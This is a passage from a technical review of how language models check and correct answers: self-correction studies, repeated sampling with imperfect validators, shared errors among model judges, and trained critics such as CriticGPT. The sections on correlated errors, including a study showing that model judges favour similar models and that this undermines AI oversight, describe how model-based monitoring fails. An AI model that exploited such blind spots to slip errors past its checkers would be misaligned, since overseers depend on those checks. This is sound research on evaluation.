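One response to the negative results is to give the critic outside evidence to check against. CRITIC, published by Gou and colleagues in 2023, lets a model consult tools such as a search engine or a calculator and revise its answer using the results. Huang and colleagues object only to revision without outside evidence, and they recommend using reliable feedback where it exists, such as the error messages from running a program. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found no successful self-correction from prompting alone on general tasks, but good results where reliable external feedback was available.

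Putting the work into a form that software can run may help for the same reason. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into logic programs, and letting them revise the programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. But of the answers the pipeline approved, 5% were wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% with DeepSeek V3.

Tools can also report errors in correct work, particularly if a model wrote the tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a correct solution to a programming problem that passed all the official tests but failed a generated one, because the reference program behind that test was unreliable. The method estimates how reliable each reference program is and discards tests from any that score below 0.95. This greatly reduced the number of correct programs that received misleading feedback.

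### A fresh context or a different model

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because the error is in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in different places. When the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared as the model's own answer, the model let it stand. When it appeared in the user's message, the model corrected it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

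1 − (accuracy after an error of its own) / (accuracy after the same error from the user).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the average by 89%.

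The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make unprompted. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is the better guide for a pipeline, which has to deal with real mistakes, and it suggests that attributing a model's output to the user helps the model catch few of the errors it would otherwise miss.

Other comparisons also favour hiding from a model that it wrote the work it is checking, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time and in another model's 44.1% of the time. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models received advice after giving a wrong answer. They corrected more of their errors when the prompt quoted their earlier reasoning as another participant's. In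 one of three comparisons, the rate rose from 23.3% to 44.8%. Keeping only the conclusion, still presented as the model's own, worked about as well in that comparison, at 43.9%.

Opening a new session appears to do less on its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews in a separate session with reviews in the session that had produced the work. Detection rates differed by six points or less for each of five types of error, and the original session had the higher rate for three. For coding problems that a model had failed several times, *Escalate on Failure* (2026) found that starting a new conversation probably helped, but only modestly.

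A different model brings different knowledge, which may be worse. Reitich had small Llama and Mistral models solve 500 arithmetic problems, each with the other's worked solution in its prompt. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, while Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With Llama's solutions, Mistral was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone, so using Llama alone would have achieved most of the gain.

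A model may also miss errors in its own work because they are hard for other checkers to find too. On *Hard2Verify*, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's difficulty with its own work does not necessarily support using a different checker. A fair test has to compare checkers on the same errors, as Pombal and colleagues did when they measured self-preference among judges.

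### Training for self-correction

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning-model outputs, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

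Models can also be trained to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models became much more accurate at verifying their own solutions after training on that task, and could also assess solutions from other models. Other researchers train a separate critic instead.

A model trained to correct itself also has to leave right answers alone. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods produced many self-corrections but poor final accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The paper's own method corrected less often and scored higher. The break-even rule predicts this result if most of the extra corrections were made to answers that were already right.

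### Which older findings still hold

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models and found that self-correction improved results on every benchmark when pooled across models. Huang and colleagues' general result, that accuracy falls when models revise without outside feedback, therefore no longer holds. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the items. In 2024, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring in a puzzle that is similarly easy to check, so newer models are probably better at this kind of checking.

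Gains were smaller for the strongest model and on questions that are hard to check. Gemini Pro went from 34.2% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the change was not significant. Mistral's model rose from 9.5% to 12.5% on the same exam, even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had few right answers to begin with and corrected a tenth of its wrong ones.

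Results for open models are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 of them, including some trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. On GSM8K, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started at 80% accuracy, then corrected 130 wrong answers and changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92%, corrected 27 and made 31 wrong, though a length limit cut off about half its reasoning.

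Some of these changes may have nothing to do with reasoning. If a model's first answer is cut off or badly formatted, the scoring program marks it wrong. A readable second answer then counts as a correction, even if the model already had the right answer. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from real changes of answer. In a small test of two very large models, self-correction appeared to add up to 27.5 points, but none of the gain came from questions where both answers were readable. When prompts tended to cut off the second answer instead, self-correction looked harmful. Unreadable first answers probably also explain part of the largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study, where Llama-3.1-8B went from an implausibly low 17.4% to 43.0%.

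False alarms, which lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones, remain the main danger even for reasoning models. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng found that repeated self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged and lowered GPT-5's. The models that didn't lose accuracy changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut that rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. The prompt didn't make the model much better at fixing errors, which Liu and Meng think probably requires training.

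The objection about unequal numbers of samples also still applies. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting, though their longer procedure makes three model calls per question. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a vote among three answers had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%. The case for an exact checker is as strong as it was in 2024. A few lines of code can test a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem without ever rejecting a correct one, so running the code would be better even on the task where self-correction works best.

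## Repeated sampling with an unreliable validator, from 2024

If a program can recognise every correct answer, even a weak model becomes useful, because the system can keep sampling until an attempt passes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, kept rising throughout. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, reached 82.9% coverage on 128 MATH problems with 100 samples per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. Google's even smaller Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems on a single attempt and 7.1% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

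To choose the right answer from these samples, the researchers tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, the method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, who reused the samples, puts plain voting at about 43%.

The extra coverage comes from right answers that the model gives too rarely to win a vote, perhaps once in 100 attempts or less. A reward model could in principle find them. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, so a better validator would usually have had valid reasoning to detect.

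In programming, tests can pick out the successful attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also cost less than one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51.

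These results measure coverage, however, because the same tests both picked the successful attempt and scored it. A developer with a new bug seldom has a test suite that already defines the correct fix. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, and on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems they failed a solution that the dataset lists as correct.

### The precision ceiling

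Iyengar derives a formula for how often repeated sampling succeeds when the gate makes mistakes. Suppose each independent attempt at a task is right with probability p, and the gate has a true-accept rate t and a false-accept rate f. A candidate is right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the gate rejects all N, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

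Because the candidates are interchangeable, a random accepted candidate is as likely to be right as the first accepted one. The probability that candidate number k is the first one accepted, and is right, is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up for k from 1 to N gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The part in brackets is the probability that the gate accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The precision ceiling is a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are right.

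The table works this out for p = 0.3 and t = 0.9.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.2 | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 64% | 72% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 79% | 99% |
| No limit | 100% | 66% | 79% | 100% |

With a single candidate, the gate lowers success from 30% to 27%. With more candidates, wrongly rejecting one right answer in ten only means that the system needs more attempts, but more attempts can't make up for accepting wrong answers. At f = 0.2, success levels off at 66% even though coverage is over 99%, and only a better gate or a better generator can raise it further.

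The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, the gate with f = 0.2 has a ceiling of about 4%, because nearly everything it accepts is wrong. These are the tasks where thousands of samples add coverage, so an imperfect gate loses most of the gain that Brown and colleagues measured.

Many systems submit the highest-scoring candidate instead. Iyengar shows that their success rate then approaches the share of right answers among candidates with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than a/s. If many of those candidates are wrong, accuracy falls with more sampling, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier beyond 400 candidates.

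The gate formula fits real models fairly well. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the precision ceiling minus the generator's single-attempt accuracy. The researchers paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers and resampled until the verifier accepted a solution, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and its predictions were better with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore use one round of verdicts on labelled outputs to estimate the benefit of resampling, without running the resampling itself.

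### Why late acceptances are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues studied what happens when unit tests are used to validate programs. They accepted programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with a few tests each. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same tasks. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program also converted every number to an integer, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers.

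Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. This limits how well many samples from a weak model can replace a strong one. If the strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 85% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, the weak model cannot match the strong one, however many attempts it makes. Several models in the study could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason.

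A wrong program that passes its tests may also do more harm than no program at all. The researchers gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted.

They attribute this to easy tasks dropping out early. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Applying Bayes' rule to these estimates gives the chances at each attempt, if the tests have rejected all earlier ones.

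| Attempt | Task is hard | Tests accept a right program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a right one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, the system shouldn't use this model at all.

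For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for a wrong answer was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the effect came from tasks with particularly poor tests. When wrong answers carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, extra attempts at passing the validator never lower the expected score.

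The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions when a problem took at most two attempts to yield an accepted one, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the solutions that took five to eight attempts, and one rejected only 24% and the other 13%. A team that checks its verifier with another model may therefore badly underestimate how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions.

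### Wrong answers from stronger models

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs the tests accepted, fewer were wrong when they came from stronger models. Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval programs and found that the tests' false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs they accept, was much higher for stronger models. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false-accept rate almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy.

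Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two studies measured different rates. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar calculated the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, the weak model gets 10% right and the strong model 90%, and the tests accept every right program.

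| | Right, accepted | Wrong | False-accept rate | Wrong, accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 100 | 900 | 1.5% | 14 | 12% |
| Strong model | 900 | 100 | 31% | 31 | 3% |

The strong model is the better choice for a user deciding whether to trust an accepted program. The false-accept rate matters more to a developer deciding whether the gate is worth running, and this gate removes over 98% of the weak model's errors but only 69% of the strong model's.

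Language-model verifiers have the same weakness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, verifiers missed substantially more of their errors and accepted only slightly more of their correct answers, probably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to correct work. In one comparison, filtering answers with GPT-4o closed three quarters of the performance gap between a 9-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, mainly because the smaller model made more errors that GPT-4o could detect.

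Resetting a validator's threshold may help if the validator gives scores, but tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set the thresholds to pass 90% of each Llama model's right answers, only nine did, about as many as expected by chance.

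### When more judges lower precision

An obvious way to strengthen a gate is to ask more judges and take the majority verdict. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of false to true accepts, so Iyengar shows that k calls lower it exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

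This happens when most judges accept the same wrong answers. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by 75% of judges, and the other 40% by only 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over very many calls accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so its false-accept rate is 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the rest, voting leaves the true-accept rate at 90%. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, voting then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

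A majority vote can raise the ceiling even when it also raises the false-accept rate. If 60% of judges instead accept each right answer, a majority vote of many judges accepts every right answer, which raises the true-accept rate from 60% to 100% and the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested this with the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each call went to a judge chosen at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but only slightly, and overall success changed by at most 0.3 points.

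On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. Success improved by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. The judges evidently disagreed more about wrong answers to these questions, so voting could reject more of them.

The judges' average error rates were not enough to predict these gains. They implied a 10-point gain on GPQA with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain, because the judges' leniency varied with the difficulty of the question. Predictions that used each question's own error rates were accurate to within 0.2 points.

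### Filtering one run, or choosing among many

A gate can do the most harm when there is only one candidate. Iyengar used recorded runs of a software agent on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, where a language model had estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Submitting a single run without a check resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting it only when the estimate was at least 50% resolved 25.1%. The gate rejected about 23% of the correct patches with no other run to replace them, and the benchmark gives no credit for withholding a wrong patch.

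The best threshold depended on the number of runs. With one run, having no gate was best. With two, a lenient threshold worked best. With four or more, a stricter one did, because the system could reject some correct patches and still have one to submit. Always submitting the highest-scoring patch avoided rejecting every patch, and with 16 runs it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points.

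Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, makes such choices from a small set of labelled tasks. It estimates how often each generator is right and how often the validator errs, then picks the generators, the number of candidates and the number of judge calls or the threshold. In each setting, its best version came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples. Making nine judge calls per candidate was never the best option.

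A system that picks at random among accepted candidates can also save computation by stopping at the first one, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be right. In simulations on CodeContests, this gave about the same success with 5% to 25% less computation.

### Errors that models share

The eight judges on MATH-500 used different models but still accepted many of the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

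Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly count as sharing an error. This would inflate the figures most for accurate models, but it is very unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

A judge's verdicts are less accurate when it shares errors with the models it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong.

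Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a version of Cohen's kappa. It compares the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Nine language-model judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference solution. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for using one leading model to check another.

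Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. With false-accept rates f₁ and f₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, it is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and are independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the study's average within model families for one type of checker, both accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, both accept 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each checker's false-accept rate to 15% would lower the figure more, to 6.8%.

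The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

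Across 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when the verifier came from a different family. This is compatible with the finding of Gorbett and colleagues, who compared two checkers of claims that neither had written, whereas Lu and colleagues varied the relation between the verifier and the generator. A verifier from another family is less likely to repeat the reasoning that produced an error, but that doesn't make two outside verifiers independent of each other.

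Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. A developer asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Counting how often both models accept both claims gives a minimum for how often they accept the same false claim. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't prove that shared errors are rare.

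For larger panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed on one of these questions, they were right only 91% of the time. On a second set, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

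A panel of models that answers questions directly has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Average correlation can also make a large group look better than it is. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote, or any other method that submits one member's answer, must fail when every member is wrong. Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often that happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions,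 or on none.

Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500. All of them failed on 5.2% of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, over twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the estimate is rough. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the most accurate one scored 92.3% on a mix of benchmarks, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Four methods for predicting which model to ask closed at most 9% of that gap, and two of them did worse than always asking the best model.

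Mixing generators to increase coverage brings a similarly small gain. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B both failed at least 95% of the time on 38 of 128 MATH problems. Splitting the samples between the two models would have added about 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6. Software agents also tend to fail on the same problems. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted systems had all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

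## Critics and verifiers that reason before deciding, from 2024

The verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 read a solution and output a number, without written reasoning. From 2024, researchers trained verifiers to write out a check before giving a verdict, much as generators reason in writing before answering. If the written check lowers the false-accept rate, it also raises the precision ceiling on repeated sampling. A generator or a programmer can also use the check to see what to fix. But writing it takes far more computation than outputting a single score, and it may contain false reports of errors.

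### The generative verifier

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a verifier to write out a check of a solution before scoring it. In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. Tim saves $34 a month, but a candidate solution gave $42 because it applied the $10 price to the pair instead of to each service, making the discounted total $8. A scalar verifier, which outputs only a score, gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price of $16 for the pair in its written check and gave the solution 0.0015.

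Their generative verifier is a language model that receives the problem, the solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step." It writes its check and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". Since a single check can contain mistakes, the system samples K checks and averages:

score = (1/K) Σᵢ P(Yes | problem, solution, checkᵢ).

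The team normally used 32 checks per solution. To get training examples for mathematics, they had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro check its own solutions against a correct one, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. That filter would be weak without the correct solution, because a guessed "Yes" or "No" is right half the time. The verifier was never given the correct solutions.

Using a 9-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before deciding to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's candidate answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on school arithmetic, raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. A scalar verifier, which outputs only a score, also improves accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the reasoning verifier with a scalar one than with no verifier.

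| Mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark | One attempt | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using any trained verifier. Having the verifier write out its reasoning before deciding added half a point on the easiest questions and about three points on the two hardest sets. This gain seems to come from the written reasoning, because a version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the scalar verifier, or slightly better. Training also mattered, since the small verifiers beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was only prompted to judge, when both used 32 votes.

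On MATH, the generative verifier needed five candidates to match the scalar verifier's result with 32. Checking each of the five 32 times means writing 160 checks, so whether this saves compute depends on how much compute the checks take.

### More solutions or more checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included that cost. If a system writes S solutions and checks each of them V times, its total cost, measured in solutions, is

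S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. For their trained verifiers λ was 2, so eight solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 unchecked solutions. A system could spend the same amount on a much larger majority vote.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and a fine-tuned copy of it as the verifier, on 128 MATH problems. The verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when both methods used the same small amount of computation, voting was more accurate. The verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Other models and tests showed the same pattern.

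| Generator and test | Verifier | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain | Gain over voting's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |
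| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

AIME problems are harder than most in MATH, and the verifier helped most there, probably because it could pick out correct answers that were too rare to win a majority vote. The smaller gains are uncertain. The GPQA test had only 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions.

Voting also stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so past that point the choice was between running checks and stopping. For systems that use checks, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide a compute budget C between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so a budget 100 times larger means about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many checks of each.

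The comparison puts verifiers at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the system submitted the highest-scoring solution rather than taking a weighted vote. Zhang and colleagues had found that a vote weighted by their verifier's scores beat a plain vote. The verifier was also as large as the generator, and a smaller one would take less compute to run.

### Combining weak verifiers

Another way to do more checking is to use many different verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gives the bad ones too much influence. Learning a weight for each verifier would normally take many labelled answers.

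Weaver instead estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the share of candidates that are right, and let tᵢ and fᵢ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of verifier i. If two verifiers make their errors independently, the share of candidates that both accept is

πtᵢtⱼ + (1 − π)fᵢfⱼ.

Suppose half the candidates are right, and two verifiers each accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Each accepts 55% of all candidates, and both accept 42.5%. If each accepted a random 55%, both would accept only about 30%. The extra agreement is evidence that their verdicts depend on a real property of the candidates. With 33 verifiers there are 528 such pairs, and Weaver searches for the error rates that best fit all of them. It then calculates the probability that each candidate is right with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to verdicts from accurate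 verifiers.

The method still needs a few labelled questions to estimate π and to turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used about 1% of each test set, or five to ten questions. They also dropped verifiers that accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing. In one experiment, dropping them raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

The main test had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 solutions to each question.

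| How the system chose an answer | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Best-ranked single reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four fifths of the average gap between voting and perfect selection, a far better result than most attempts to combine judges. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than the best-ranked one alone, so Weaver's weights and filtering evidently matter.

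The formula's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Verifiers that share a mistake agree more often than chance, and the formula would treat that agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less and less because they shared biases on hard questions. With a smaller generator and verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, against 57.2% for voting and 97.4% for perfect selection. The last figure is partly luck, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and 100 attempts will often include the right letter by accident.

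Running 33 verifiers on 100 solutions takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. This model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a small fraction of the compute. Its training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so a developer with a different kind of task would probably have to train a new model.

### Critics for code

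A score is enough to choose between candidates, but someone repairing a program needs to know what is wrong with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. It quotes parts of an answer and comments on each. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name could pass this check, as "/safedir2" would.

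Training a critic requires knowing which comments are good, but people often can't tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is true. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which had found the bug. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to score highly with it.

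CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes instead of inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

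Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more trivial complaints and more invented problems. The team made this trade-off adjustable. For each program, the system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of quoted passages.

Raising b favours longer critiques, which miss less but make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. If a pipeline repairs whatever the critic reports and its generator is already strong, the break-even rule for self-correction suggests a low b, because most of the generator's programs have nothing to fix.

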